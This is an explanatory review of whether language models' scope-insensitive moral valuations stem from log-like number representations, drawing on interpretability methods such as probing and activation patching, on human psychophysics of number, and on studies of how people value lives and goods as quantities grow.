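# Compressed number representations and scope insensitivity in language models' moral tradeoffs

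## The question and the terms it needs

Scope insensitivity is the tendency for the value placed on a good to rise much less than the increase in its amount warrants. Psychologists and economists have studied it in people for decades. In the best-known survey, respondents offered about as much money to save 2,000 migrating birds as to save 200,000. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, now take part in decisions about money and welfare. For example, Marks and Vollberg (2026) note in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* that the trading platform Robinhood lets customers authorise AI agents to trade for them. Researchers have therefore started to ask whether the models undervalue large quantities as people do, and if so, why.

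Suppose a health ministry asks an adviser, who could be a civil servant or a language model, to value one project and, a week later, another. The first is a clean well that would save 10 lives in a village, and the adviser values it at 1 million dollars. The second is a vaccine that would save 1,000 lives, among similar people and with similar certainty. A scope-sensitive adviser would value the vaccine at about 100 million dollars, while a scope-insensitive one might say 3 million. Neither of the scope-insensitive adviser's answers looks odd by itself, so the problem shows only when someone compares them.

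The word "warrants" in the definition carries a moral assumption. Dickert, Västfjäll and colleagues (2015), in *Scope Insensitivity*, start from the principle that all lives have equal value. If X is the response to one victim and N is the number of victims, the total response should then be R = X × N, a straight line, provided that saving the thousandth life costs no less than saving the first. They also allow the line to bend upward when a loss is so large that it threatens the survival of a whole group and each further life matters more. The philosopher John Taurek rejected adding up lives altogether. He held that someone choosing between saving one person and saving fifty should toss a coin, so that everyone gets the same chance. A curve that flattens as numbers grow looks like a mistake when it describes lives, but it may be sensible for money or ordinary market goods, since a tenth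 loaf of bread is worth less to a household than the first.

### From the page to the choice

A decision about a quantity involves four steps. The quantity starts as a written number. The adviser forms an internal representation of that number, which is activity in a brain or a long list of numbers inside a model. The adviser then gives the quantity a value, and finally makes a choice, such as funding the vaccine instead of the well.

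Each of these steps can be proportional or compressed independently of the others. Written digits are compressed because a number gains only one digit each time it grows tenfold, whereas tally marks would grow in proportion. A compressed representation can still lead to a proportional answer. A slide rule, for example, spaces its numbers logarithmically but multiplies correctly, because the user reads the number printed at the mark, not its distance along the rule. The reverse can also happen, as when an accountant knows a sum to the cent but thinks the second million does its owner less good than the first.

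Valuing outcomes and choosing between them are separate steps. Both advisers would save 1,000 lives rather than 10, since any rising value curve ranks the larger number higher. They can disagree when the options force a trade, such as between a sure rescue of 50 people and a one-in-ten chance of rescuing 1,000. On a proportional curve, the gamble is worth 100 lives, so the adviser takes it. If value grows as the square root of lives, the gamble scores 3.2 against 7.1 for the sure rescue, so the adviser takes the sure rescue. A chooser could also have a compressed value curve but ignore it and follow a rule such as choosing the larger expected number. Marks and Vollberg therefore measured the two steps separately, asking models in some prompts to rate how winning or losing a sum would feel, and in others to choose between gambles and sure amounts over the same sums.

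### Log and power scales

On a log-like, or compressed, scale, equal ratios take up equal distances, so 10 is as far from 100 as 100 is from 1,000. In people, the classic sign of such a scale is Weber's law, under which the smallest noticeable difference is a fixed fraction of the quantity. Power scales lie between proportional and logarithmic scales. Their response to a quantity n grows as n^b, where b is the compression exponent. The scale is proportional when b is 1 and more compressed as b gets smaller. Dickert and colleagues express the flattened valuation of lives as R = X × N^b, with b between 0 and 1.

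| Lives saved (n) | Proportional (b = 1) | Power, b = 0.5 | Power, b = 0.01 | Logarithm (base 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.000 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.2 | 1.023 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 10.0 | 1.047 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 31.6 | 1.072 | 3 |

If value is the logarithm of lives saved, saving 1,000 lives is worth only three times as much as saving 10, though it saves a hundred times as many people. The adviser who answered 3 million dollars valued lives this way. If value is instead the number of lives saved raised to the power 0.5, saving 1,000 lives is worth ten times as much as saving 10.

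An exponent b near zero gives almost logarithmic spacing. In the table's column for b = 0.01, each tenfold step adds about 0.024, and in general (n^b − 1)/b approaches the natural logarithm of n as b shrinks towards zero. But as a formula for value, n^0.01 makes 1,000 lives worth only 5 percent more than 10, while the logarithm makes them worth three times as much. Moving the zero point changes ratios of value but not the distances between numbers, so an exponent fitted to distances between a model's internal states cannot simply carry over to its value curve. The logarithm also gives a single life a value of zero. Using the logarithm of n + 1 fixes this and changes the ratio from 3 to about 2.9.

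### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model processes text as tokens, which can be whole words or parts of words. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026). Model families also split numbers differently. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) describes two common schemes: Alibaba's Qwen models use one token per digit, while newer Llama models and the latest open GPT models have a single token for every number of up to three digits. The number 100 is therefore one token in Llama 3 and three in Qwen, but four in Mistral, which adds a token for the leading space (*Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, 2026). When the three-digit scheme splits numbers from left to right, "1000" becomes "100" followed by "0".

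The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, which its layers then revise one after another. The list for a given token at a given layer is called a hidden state, or an activation. The Llama model that Cacioli (2026) studied for *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* has 32 layers, and each hidden state has 4,096 entries. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It picks the next token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs again.

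Within a layer, a mechanism called attention lets each position draw on the states of earlier positions, but not later ones. In a model with one token per digit, if the preceding text is the same, the hidden state at the "1" of "1000" is therefore identical to the one at the "1" of "10". Only the last digit's state can reflect the whole number, so Cacioli reads the hidden state there.

Number geometry means how the distances between a model's hidden states for different numbers depend on those numbers. In a representative measurement, Cacioli placed 26 numbers between 1 and 1,000 in short neutral sentences, recorded the hidden states and computed the distance between each of the 325 pairs. He then compared how well the distances fit three formulas, based on the difference between the two numbers, between their logarithms, and between their powers n^b. The hidden states for 100 and 1,000 should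 be ten times as far apart as those for 10 and 100 if the plain difference fits best, and equally far apart if the logarithmic difference does.

### What probes and activation patching can show

Distances don't show whether the rest of the model can use the arrangement. A probe is a simple function that researchers train to predict a quantity from the hidden states. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) uses linear probes to predict the base-2 logarithm of a written number. A linear probe multiplies each entry of the hidden state by a weight and adds up the results. The test has to use numbers outside the training set, because a probe with 4,096 weights can fit 26 training numbers perfectly whatever the states contain. If the probe also predicts the logarithms of new numbers well, the hidden states contain information about the size of the numbers.

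Finding information in a model's hidden states does not show that the model uses it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) recovered linguistic properties from models that could not use those properties in their task. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examined a probe that tells true statements from false ones in Gemma-2-9B, a Google model. It split the hidden states into smaller components and switched these off in groups. Removing components that mattered both to the probe and to the model's behaviour flipped up to 27 percent of the outputs, compared with 6 percent for components that mattered only to the probe and 1 percent for random ones. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) credit early probing work with a rich catalogue of what model states contain, and urge care in drawing conclusions from it.

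Activation patching directly tests whether a model uses the information in a hidden state, by changing part of that state and watching the output. Lincroft and colleagues explain it with landmarks. A model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter saves one hidden state from the Eiffel Tower run, runs the Colosseum text again, and overwrites the state at the same layer and corresponding position with the saved one. If the answer changes to "Paris", the saved state was enough to produce the difference between the two answers. For a judgement about lives, the experimenter would save the state at "1,000" in a question about a rescue, insert it where the same question has "10", and see whether the model's valuation rises. Cacioli uses a finer version that shifts the state only along the direction that a probe links to magnitude, and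 compares the effect with that of shifts in random directions.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish two tests that people tend to confuse. Copying a state from a normal run into an altered one tests whether that state is sufficient to restore a behaviour, while copying from the altered run into the normal one tests whether it is necessary. The results can differ. If two components can each supply the number alone, disrupting one changes nothing, even though both supply it. Real models have such backups, and in one case that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup compensated for about 70 percent of the lost effect. A patch that changes nothing is therefore weak evidence that a model ignores the patched state.

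Even a successful patching experiment supports a conclusion only about the kind of prompt the experimenter tried. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, add that a component's effect may change when another component changes, which patching one place at a time generally cannot detect. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports experiments in which interventions often pushed hidden states outside the range the model produces by itself. Its worked examples show that such states can activate pathways that are normally inactive. The output may then change as the experimenter predicted, but because of those pathways rather than the mechanism being tested.

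### The hypothesis

The hypothesis under test is that language models make scope-insensitive judgements because they represent numbers on a roughly logarithmic scale. If so, a model would undervalue 1,000 lives because its hidden states for 10 and 1,000 are only two tenfold steps apart, and the value it computes grows with those steps rather than with the number of lives.

Psychologists and economists have proposed much the same thing about people. *Assessing “Economic Value”* considers whether people respond too weakly to dollar amounts because they map a written figure such as "100" inexactly onto a mental magnitude. Slovic (2024), in *Valuing life*, compares people's weakening response to each additional life with the way the eye and ear respond less and less to added light and sound. *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (2021) traces people's reluctance to take small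 gambles to noise in their mental representations of the payoffs. Its theory covers only intuitive estimates, not values that people calculate explicitly. A similar limit seems natural for models, because one that writes out a value per life and multiplies it by 1,000 can reach a proportional answer however its hidden states are spaced.

The hypothesis requires that a model represent numbers on a roughly logarithmic scale, that it use this representation when it forms a moral judgement, and that the resulting value stay compressed rather than being converted back, as it is when someone reads a number off a slide rule. Scope insensitivity could also have other causes. Marks and Vollberg point out that models learn from text full of human reports of feelings about outcomes, so a model may have learned people's scope-insensitive valuations directly, without its number representations playing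 any causal role. The answer format may also produce the effect. On a scale that stops at 50, a respondent who rates saving 10 lives at 5 cannot give saving 1,000 lives the proportional rating of 500.

The geometry account and the learned-valuation account predict different results when the good being counted changes. If the compression comes from how the model represents numbers, it should flatten judgements about lives, dollars and litres of paint in much the same way. If models have learned from people what particular goods are worth, the curve for lives can differ from the curve for money, even where the hidden states for the numbers keep the same spacing. Patching tests this more directly. If the geometry is responsible, shifting a hidden state from 10 towards 100 should raise the valuation by about as much as shifting it from 100 towards 1,000.

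## How people represent numbers

The idea of a log-like number scale comes from psychophysics, the study of how sensations depend on physical quantities. Weber's law takes its name from the German physiologist Ernst Weber, who described it in the 1830s. If I is the size of a stimulus and ΔI is the smallest change a person can detect, the law is

ΔI / I = w

The constant w is the Weber fraction. A person with a Weber fraction of 0.2 can only just tell 10 from 12, or 100 from 120.

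In 1860 Gustav Fechner turned this into a law of sensation by assuming that every just-noticeable change adds the same amount to the sensation S. A small change in sensation is then dS = c × dI/I, and adding up these changes gives

S = c × log(I) + constant

At a Weber fraction of 0.2, going from 10 to 100 takes about 12.6 just-noticeable steps, as does going from 100 to 1,000, so the two intervals are equally long on Fechner's scale. Weber's law describes only which differences people can detect, so to build the scale Fechner also had to assume that all just-noticeable differences feel the same size. In the 1950s the psychologist S. S. Stevens found that people's direct estimates of intensity mostly followed power functions rather than Fechner's logarithmic function.

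Number is an unusual candidate for such laws because no sense organ registers it. Nieder and Miller (2003), in *Coding of Cognitive Magnitude*, point out that two bicycles and two cows are both "two" whatever they look like. Compression in the eye or ear therefore cannot explain a compressed scale for numbers.

### Comparing written digits

Educated adults almost never mistake which of two digits is larger, so Moyer and Landauer (1967), in *Time required for Judgements of Numerical Inequality*, timed their answers. People answered faster the further apart the digits were, a pattern called the distance effect. For example, they judged 1 against 9 faster than 1 against 2. Counting from one digit to the other would produce the opposite pattern, and retrieving each comparison from memory would not obviously explain it. The times fitted an equation already used for comparisons of physical magnitudes.

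Parkman (1971) reported that, at equal distance, people compare small digits faster than large ones, for example 1 and 2 faster than 8 and 9. Psychologists now call this the size effect. Parkman explained both this and the distance effect without a compressed scale. In this model, an internal counter runs upwards until it reaches the smaller digit, and the person then picks the other digit as the larger. Small digits stop the counter early, which produces the size effect. The distance effect follows because the smaller digit tends to be lower when the two digits are further apart. Among the digits 1 to 9, the smaller digit averages 4.5 in pairs one apart and 3.5 in pairs three apart.

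Banks, Fujii and Kayra-Stuart (1976) list several problems with the counter model in *Semantic Congruity Effects in Comparative Judgments of Magnitudes of Digits*. If people identified a digit by counting up to it, they would take longer to name large digits than small ones, but they don't. The distance between two digits also still affects how quickly people compare them after allowing for the size of the smaller digit. Moyer and Landauer (1973) reanalysed Parkman's reaction times in *Determinants of reaction time for digit inequality judgments* and found them consistent with their own account.

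A compressed scale explains both effects, since 1 and 2 lie almost six times as far apart as 8 and 9 on a logarithmic scale. But reaction times also depend on how people reach a decision. When Banks and colleagues timed 13 students, picking the larger of 8 and 9 took 578 milliseconds and picking the smaller took 654. For 1 and 2, picking the smaller was faster, at 535 milliseconds compared with 548 for the larger. Distance on a scale is the same whichever digit people have to pick, so it cannot produce this pattern. Banks and colleagues proposed that people first sort digits roughly into "large" and "small", and answer faster when the label matches the instruction. Their model still uses a compressed scale, but only to explain why the dividing line between the two groups usually falls among the small digits.

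### Placing numbers on a line

A more direct method is to have people place numbers on a line. In experiments by Siegler and Opfer (2003) and others, children saw a line from 0 to 100 and pointed to where a given number belonged. Kindergarteners put the numbers in the right order but spaced the small ones too far apart, and might place 10 near the middle. Psychologists interpreted this as reflecting a mental number line, an internal scale on which each number has a position, with the large ones crowded together.

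Western children see rulers, books and lift buttons before they start school, so testing them cannot show how people picture the number scale without that exposure. Dehaene, Izard and colleagues (2008), in *Log or Linear?*, therefore gave the task to the Mundurucu, an Amazonian people with few number words and little schooling. The 33 participants, adults and children, saw a line with one dot at the left end and ten at the right. They saw sets of dots, or heard tones or number words, and pointed to a place on the line for each. The two practice trials covered only 1 and 10, and nobody told participants whether their answers were right.

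The placements kept the numbers in order but spaced them unevenly, with 3 or 4 at the middle of the line. The middle of a line from 1 to 10 is 5.5 on a linear scale and about 3.2, the square root of 10, on a logarithmic scale. American adults placed number words and sets of 1 to 10 dots linearly, but they too compressed sequences of tones and sets of 10 to 100 dots, which are harder to count.

Mundurucu participants with a year or two of education placed Portuguese number words logarithmically on the line, while those with more education placed them linearly. The more educated group still compressed Mundurucu number words and sets of up to ten dots. Even participants over 40 compressed the range from 1 to 10, so age alone did not make placement linear. American children place numbers linearly on a line to 100 by first or second grade, but some compress a line to 1,000 until fourth or sixth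 grade. Dehaene and colleagues concluded that people start with a logarithmic sense of number and that education adds a linear one alongside it.

Other groups fit this history less well. *Number Concepts without Number Lines in an Indigenous Group* reports that the Yupno of Papua New Guinea have number concepts but no number line. According to *More linear than log?*, Yupno adults consistently put numbers at one end of the line or the other, as did some of the Mundurucu. The same paper found that a linear model fitted the dot placements of 3- to 5-year-olds better than a logarithmic one, which counts against the view that the logarithmic scale comes first. People may also solve the task by a strategy, such as judging a number as a share of the whole line. *Money counts* describes the argument that such placements need not reflect any internal scale.

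### Drift towards recent and average values

According to the most developed alternative, people pull uncertain estimates towards values they have recently seen, or towards the average. Researchers on both sides of this dispute measure the bend in people's estimates with a number λ, which is 0 for a straight line and 1 for a fully logarithmic curve. On a number line that ends at 30, someone with a λ of 1 would place 15 dots at about the position of 24.

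Cicchini, Anobile and Burr (2014), in *Compressive mapping of number to space reflects dynamic encoding mechanisms*, asked five adults to place sets of dots on a line from 1 to 100. When the adults also had to do a difficult visual task, λ, the measure of compression, rose from 0.11 to 0.38. Their answers shifted towards the number from the previous trial, which had an average weight of 0.12 when they did both tasks. At that weight, someone who has just seen 80 dots would place a set of 40 at about 45. A statistical artefact might also have linked answers to the number on the next trial, but there was no such link. A simulated observer that used a linear scale and blended each number with its previous answer reproduced the compression.

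However, there is nothing to drift towards on the first trial. In *Development of Numerosity Estimation*, Kim and Opfer found first-trial λ values of 0.60 and 0.70 in two groups of adults, and 1.00 in 5- and 6-year-olds. The adults' answers then became more linear as the trials went on, although drift should have made them more curved.

Cicchini, Anobile and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty and Prior Assumptions, Rather Than Innate Logarithmic Encoding*, confirmed the first-trial result with 78 adults and offered a different source for the pull. Someone who has seen only the line can still guess that the answer lies near its middle. A good estimator mixes that guess with the evidence and relies on it more when the evidence is noisy:

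answer = (1 − p) × number + p × middle of the line

where p is the variance of the evidence divided by the summed variances of the evidence and the guess. One of their simulated observers has a guess with a standard deviation of 9 on a line to 30, and evidence whose variance is four times the number of dots. For 6 dots, p is 0.23 and the answer is about 8. For 24 dots, p is 0.54 and the answer is about 19. Both numbers are 9 away from the middle, but the larger one moves more than twice as far towards it, so the line flattens at the top.

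The same reasoning should apply to things other than numbers. Cicchini and colleagues had 45 people place colour patches on a line running from peach to green, and made the hues noisier towards the green end. First-trial placements were almost fully logarithmic (λ = 0.98). When they put the noise at the peach end for another 45 people, the curve bent the other way. The brain is unlikely to store hues logarithmically, and even less likely to reverse the scale whenever the noise is reversed.

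The colour experiment makes log-like placement much weaker evidence for a log-like scale than it seemed in 2008. The children's λ of 1.00 also looks less impressive because the logarithmic curve explained only 14 percent of the variance in their first answers. But a pull towards the middle does not move the middle number, so it could not by itself have put 3 or 4 at the centre of the Mundurucu line. It also bends the line downwards only if evidence about large numbers is noisier, so this explanation also requires people's sense of large numbers to be less exact.

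How much people compress numbers depends on the format and on how quickly they answer. In first-trial data that Kim and Opfer collected with Arabic numerals, adults showed no compression (λ = −0.05) and children showed some (λ = 0.34). *Fast or Slow?* found that educated adults gave linear placements when they answered slowly and compressed ones when they answered quickly about dots. Adults can evidently place a written number such as "1,000" correctly, even though their comparison times for digits still show the distance and size effects.

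### A linear scale with growing noise

A compressed scale is not the only way to get Weber's law. Perhaps the internal values of numbers are evenly spaced, but each value varies from one occasion to the next, and varies more for larger numbers. Let the internal value of N average N with a standard deviation of wN, and let that of M average M with a standard deviation of wM. If the two vary independently and follow normal distributions, their difference averages N − M and has a standard deviation of w√(N² + M²). A person who picks the number with the larger internal value then chooses N with probability

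P = Φ[(N − M) / (w√(N² + M²))] = Φ[(r − 1) / (w√(r² + 1))], where r = N/M

Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a given point. Dividing top and bottom by M turns the first form into the second, which contains only the ratio, so choosing between 20 and 10 is exactly as hard as choosing between 2,000 and 1,000.

On a logarithmic scale with constant noise, the internal values average ln N and ln M, and both have a standard deviation of w. Their difference averages ln r and has a standard deviation of w√2, so

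P = Φ[ln r / (w√2)]

This too depends only on the ratio. With w = 0.2, the two accounts give these figures, where the gap is the average difference divided by its standard deviation:

| Ratio N/M | Gap, linear scale with growing noise | Correct choices | Gap, log scale with constant noise | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.336 | 63.2% | 0.337 | 63.2% |
| 2 | 2.24 | 98.7% | 2.45 | 99.3% |
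| 10 | 4.48 | 99.9996% | 8.14 | practically 100% |

Counting wrong choices can't distinguish the two scales. Both accounts predict 75 percent correct at a ratio of about 1.21. At a ratio of 2, their predicted error rates differ by about six in a thousand, and a slightly different value of w would hide that difference. At a ratio of 10, the linear account predicts four errors in a million, far fewer than occasional lapses of attention would cause.

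On the linear scale, the average internal value of 1,000 is a hundred times that of 10, so someone could obey Weber's law and still value lives in proportion to their number.

Real noise may not follow either account exactly. In the dot task of Cicchini and colleagues, the spread of answers grew roughly as the number to the power 0.52, or 0.36 under the double task. Under the linear account with Weber's law, the power would be 1. The answers also include noise from pointing at the line, so their spread is an imperfect measure of the noise in the scale.

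### Telling the two scales apart

Cantlon and colleagues used the linear account to reinterpret the Mundurucu results. They suggested that participants had a linear scale but placed each number by its similarity to the two ends of the line, and similarity depends on ratios. Dehaene, Izard and colleagues (2009) replied in *Response to Comment on “Log or Linear?”* that people would then need separate internal measures of distance and similarity, and that it would be odd for them not to use the distance measure when placing numbers in space. They added that the linear account does not explain why the same person would place Portuguese number words linearly and Mundurucu ones logarithmically.

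They also describe a test that avoids this argument by using the shape of the noise. If the noise is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, it should have a longer tail towards high numbers when plotted on a linear scale. If it is symmetrical on a linear scale, plotting it logarithmically should stretch the tail towards low numbers.

Nieder and Miller tested whether monkeys' brain cells represent numbers on a compressed scale. Two monkeys saw between one and five dots, remembered the number for a second, and released a lever when a later display matched it. The researchers recorded from 352 cells in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. While the first display was visible, 131 of the cells were tuned to number, which means they fired most for one number and progressively less for numbers further from it. Nieder and Miller fitted a symmetrical bell curve to the responses on four scales.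 The average fit, where 1 is perfect, was 0.72 on a linear scale, 0.83 and 0.86 on power scales with exponents of 0.5 and 0.33, and 0.89 on a logarithmic scale. The curves also had nearly constant width on the logarithmic scale, and the monkeys' errors also fit compressed scales better than the linear one.

These recordings are evidence against evenly spaced values with symmetrical noise, at least for small sets of dots. They distinguish less clearly between a logarithm and a strongly compressed power, since fits of 0.86 and 0.89 are close and the numbers stopped at five. Roitman, Brannon and Platt (2007), in *Monotonic Coding of Numerosity in Macaque Lateral Intraparietal Area*, found other cells, further back in the brain, whose firing changes steadily as the number of dots goes from 2 to 32, with no preferred number. They suggest that such cells may add up the items and pass the result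 to number-tuned cells. Seidler, Westendorff and Nieder (2026), in *Sensorimotor transformation of number in the primate parietal cortex*, found cells tuned to the planned number in monkeys that had to make a set number of hand movements. The cells' combined activity also reflected the animals' tendency to make too many or too few movements.

Arithmetic can also test whether animals represent numbers on a linear or a logarithmic scale. On a linear scale, an animal could add two quantities by laying the lengths that represent them end to end, but on a logarithmic scale the same operation would multiply them. Cicchini and colleagues cite monkeys that add symbols almost linearly as evidence against a logarithmic code. The evidence is indirect, because an animal could convert logarithmic values back to quantities before adding them.

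Estimates can also reveal more than choices about which scale people use. *Endogenous precision of the number sense* compared linear and logarithmic scales in models of both tasks. For estimates, the logarithmic version was better by more than 380 points on the Bayesian information criterion, a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters. For choices of the larger quantity, it was better by 2.1 points when the researchers pooled all participants and worse by 2.6 when they fitted each person separately. The formulas above predict this near tie.

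### Why a log scale might be efficient

A brain that can keep only so many quantities distinct gains most by separating the ones it meets often. This is the idea behind efficient coding, and with two assumptions it yields a logarithm. One is that small numbers are commoner, with the frequency of n proportional to 1/n. The other is that resolution follows frequency, so the scale gives each number an amount of room proportional to how often it occurs. The position of n is then the running total of the room given to every number up to it:

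s(n) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n ≈ ln n + 0.577

Under the 1/n rule, the numbers 10, 100 and 1,000 are at positions 2.93, 5.19 and 7.49. The distance from 10 to 100 is 2.26 and the distance from 100 to 1,000 is 2.30, close to the 2.303 that the natural logarithm gives for every tenfold increase. The distances are similar because numbers between 10 and 100 occur about as often in total as numbers between 100 and 1,000, so they get about the same space on the scale. The rule also implies Weber's law, because consecutive numbers near n are only about 1/n apart on the scale, so a constant imprecision in position covers a range of numbers that grows in proportion to n.

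Changing either assumption changes the curve. If resolution followed the square root of frequency, the code would be the running total of 1/√n, which grows roughly as √n, giving a compression exponent of 0.5. If frequency fell as n to the power −0.77, as Cacioli measured in web text, the exponent would be about 0.23. Efficient coding therefore predicts compression under a wide range of conditions, but it predicts an exact logarithm only when resolution falls as 1/n.

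The derivation also assumes that the frequencies of numbers are fixed, but people seem to adjust to the numbers they expect. In *Endogenous precision of the number sense*, participants' judgements were less precise when the numbers in the task came from a wider range. A scale learned once from a lifetime of numbers would not change between tasks.

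## How people value lives as the number grows

Economists often measure the value of things nobody sells, such as clean air or wild birds, by asking people what they would pay for them, a method called contingent valuation. The Congressional Research Service's *Natural Resources* lists air quality at the Grand Canyon and the damage from the Exxon Valdez oil spill among the method's uses.

The bird survey grew out of that spill, in which the tanker released about 11 million gallons of crude oil off Alaska in 1989. Exxon hired Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues to examine contingent valuation before the expected court case, and they reported the results in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (1992). One of them later wrote that Exxon did not influence the studies' topics or conduct.

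In a 1991 survey, 1,205 shoppers at two malls in Georgia read about migratory waterfowl that die in uncovered ponds of waste oil. Each shopper read one of three versions, in which nets over the ponds would prevent about 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 deaths a year. The shoppers then stated the most their household would pay each year, through higher prices, for the nets. The mean answers were 80, 78 and 88 dollars, and the median was 25 dollars in all three groups.

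A rise from 80 to 88 dollars for 100 times as many birds corresponds to a compression exponent of about 0.02. These means are imprecise, because a few people named large sums even after the researchers excluded 29 percent of the answers as protests, outliers or otherwise unusable. The standard deviations imply a 95 percent interval for the difference between the smallest and largest versions, from a fall of about 21 dollars to a rise of about 37. People may therefore have responded somewhat to the number of birds, but far less than the proportional answer of 8,000 dollars would require. The questionnaire may also have blurred the contrast by describing the deaths as "much less than 1 percent", "less than 1 percent" and "about 2 percent" of the 8.5 million waterfowl on the migration route, so people who looked at the percentages saw only small shares.

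Payments rose more in a survey by Richard Carson and Robert Mitchell about the risk of dying from chlorinated drinking water. Willingness to pay rose from $3.78 to $15.23 when the risk was 600 times as large. This corresponds to an exponent of 0.22, meaning that people would pay about 65 percent more for each tenfold increase in risk.

Judgements that involve no payment also grow more slowly than the number of deaths. Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1997), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, cite experiments in which the perceived size of a war grew as its death toll raised to the power 0.32. At that rate, a war with nine times the deaths seems about twice as large. *Public risk perception and emotion on Twitter during the Covid-19 pandemic* fitted the same kind of curve to Twitter users' reactions to daily national death counts, and the statistically significant exponents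 ranged from 0.085 to 0.36.

### Four patterns that people confuse

Writers on this subject often group together four patterns that need different comparisons to detect.

| Pattern | Comparison | Typical claim |
|---|---|---|
| Flattening value curve | Saving 10 people or 1,000 | The larger rescue is worth more, but not 100 times more |
| Weight on the proportion saved | Saving 4,500 people out of 11,000 or out of 250,000 | The rescue is worth more in the smaller group |
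| Compassion fade | Helping one child or eight | The group gets less help than the single child |
| Identified-victim effect | Helping a named child or an unnamed one | The named child gets more help |

Psychophysical numbing is the tendency to value saving a fixed number of lives less when more lives are at risk. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues explain it with prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's model of choice, in which people judge gains and losses from a reference point and each further unit affects them less. Suppose the reference point is zero deaths and distress grows as the square root of the death toll. Cutting deaths from 2,000 to 1,000 then reduces distress by 13.1 units, while cutting them from 99,000 to 98,000 reduces it by only 1.6.

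Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues asked 162 students about sending a water-purification plane to camps for Rwandan refugees. The plane would keep about 1,500 disease victims alive each day, whichever camp it went to. The analysis left out students who thought the plane would save more people in a small camp. The rest rated its benefit on a scale from 0 to 8, giving it 6.46 for camps of 11,000 people and 4.54 for camps of 250,000. They chose to send it to small camps 93 percent of the time and to large ones 59 percent of the time.

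A flattening curve would produce this result, but so would a preference for meeting a higher percentage of a camp's need. The timing of the aid helps distinguish these explanations. The plane met 45 percent of a small camp's need for clean water and 2 percent of a large camp's, whether it came before or after most other aid, so someone who looked only at the proportion would value early and late aid equally. On a square-root curve, late aid is worth more because it brings the death toll closer to zero. With the figures in the scenarios, that curve predicts that timing should matter about 70 percent as much as camp size. It mattered only about a quarter as much, with ratings of 5.73 for late aid and 5.27 for early aid, and it had no significant effect on decisions to send the plane. Most of the camp-size effect therefore seems to come from the weight people gave to proportions.

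In another experiment, 165 students imagined running a charitable foundation and stated how many lives a treatment would have to save each year to deserve 10 million dollars. About 65 percent said a treatment had to save more lives if the disease was deadlier. Their median answers were 9,000 lives for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year and 100,000 lives for one that killed 290,000. Another 28 percent gave the same number for every disease, with a median of 100. The students then ranked three treatments, knowing how many lives each would save. Most ranked them by that number, and about 16 percent ranked them by the proportion saved.

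Later results are mixed. Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization?*, repeated two of the refugee experiments with 4,799 participants. The plane experiment replicated twice. In the other, students had originally favoured saving 4,500 refugees in a small camp over saving 4,500 in a large one when they compared each programme with unrelated road or employment projects. Three attempts to replicate this found the opposite preference. The two results may differ because the plane scenarios stated the percentages, with aid raising the share of need met from 5 to 50 percent in a small camp but from 5 to 7 percent in a large one.

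The full title of Slovic's *Psychic Numbing and Genocide* quotes Mother Teresa: "If I look at the mass I will never act." *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* distinguishes help that levels off as the number of victims grows from help that declines. Only a decline means that people value saving more victims less than saving fewer.

The best-known evidence for a decline is Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov's finding that people were more willing to contribute to one identified sick child than to a group of eight, though the number made no such difference when the children were unidentified. This result did not replicate among 1,835 Americans, who could give up to 5 imaginary dollars towards a 500,000-dollar treatment that would save either one child or all eight. Neither the number of children nor their identification had a detectable effect. This counts against compassion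 fade but is still a case of scope insensitivity, because the same budget would have saved eight times as many children.

People tend to care more about a victim who has been identified. This effect can occur when the number of victims stays the same, so it is a poor measure of how people respond to quantity. In *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, Small and Loewenstein (2003) tested a weak form of identification and found that donors' concern increased when the recipient had already been chosen, even though donors learned nothing personal about the recipient. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) argue that identifiable victims attract more sympathy and therefore too large a share of resources.

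Identifying a victim has, at best, a small average effect on helping. Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley combined 41 effects from 22 experiments in 2016 and found a correlation of 0.05, so identification explained about 0.25% of the variation in helping. The three largest experiments found almost no effect. Maier and colleagues (2024) repeated the 2007 study and found no effect. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an atlas of replications, reports that they estimated the proportion of variance explained at 0.000, with a confidence interval up to 0.003. Maier and colleagues also reanalyzed Lee and Feeley's data, correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results, and found an average correlation of 0.002.

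### A number on its own is hard to judge

How strongly people respond to numbers depends a lot on whether they judge one option alone (separate evaluation) or several together (joint evaluation). Erlandsson (2021), in *Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested in separate evaluation*, describes an experiment in which people offered no more to save 200 polar bears than to save 100 when they saw only one project. When they saw both, they offered almost twice as much for the larger one.

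The same thing happens with goods that involve no compassion. People offered more for a 5,000-entry dictionary in perfect condition than for a 10,000-entry dictionary with a torn cover when they saw only one of them. When they saw both, they offered more for the larger one. Anyone can see that 10,000 entries is twice 5,000, but few people know whether it is a lot for a dictionary.

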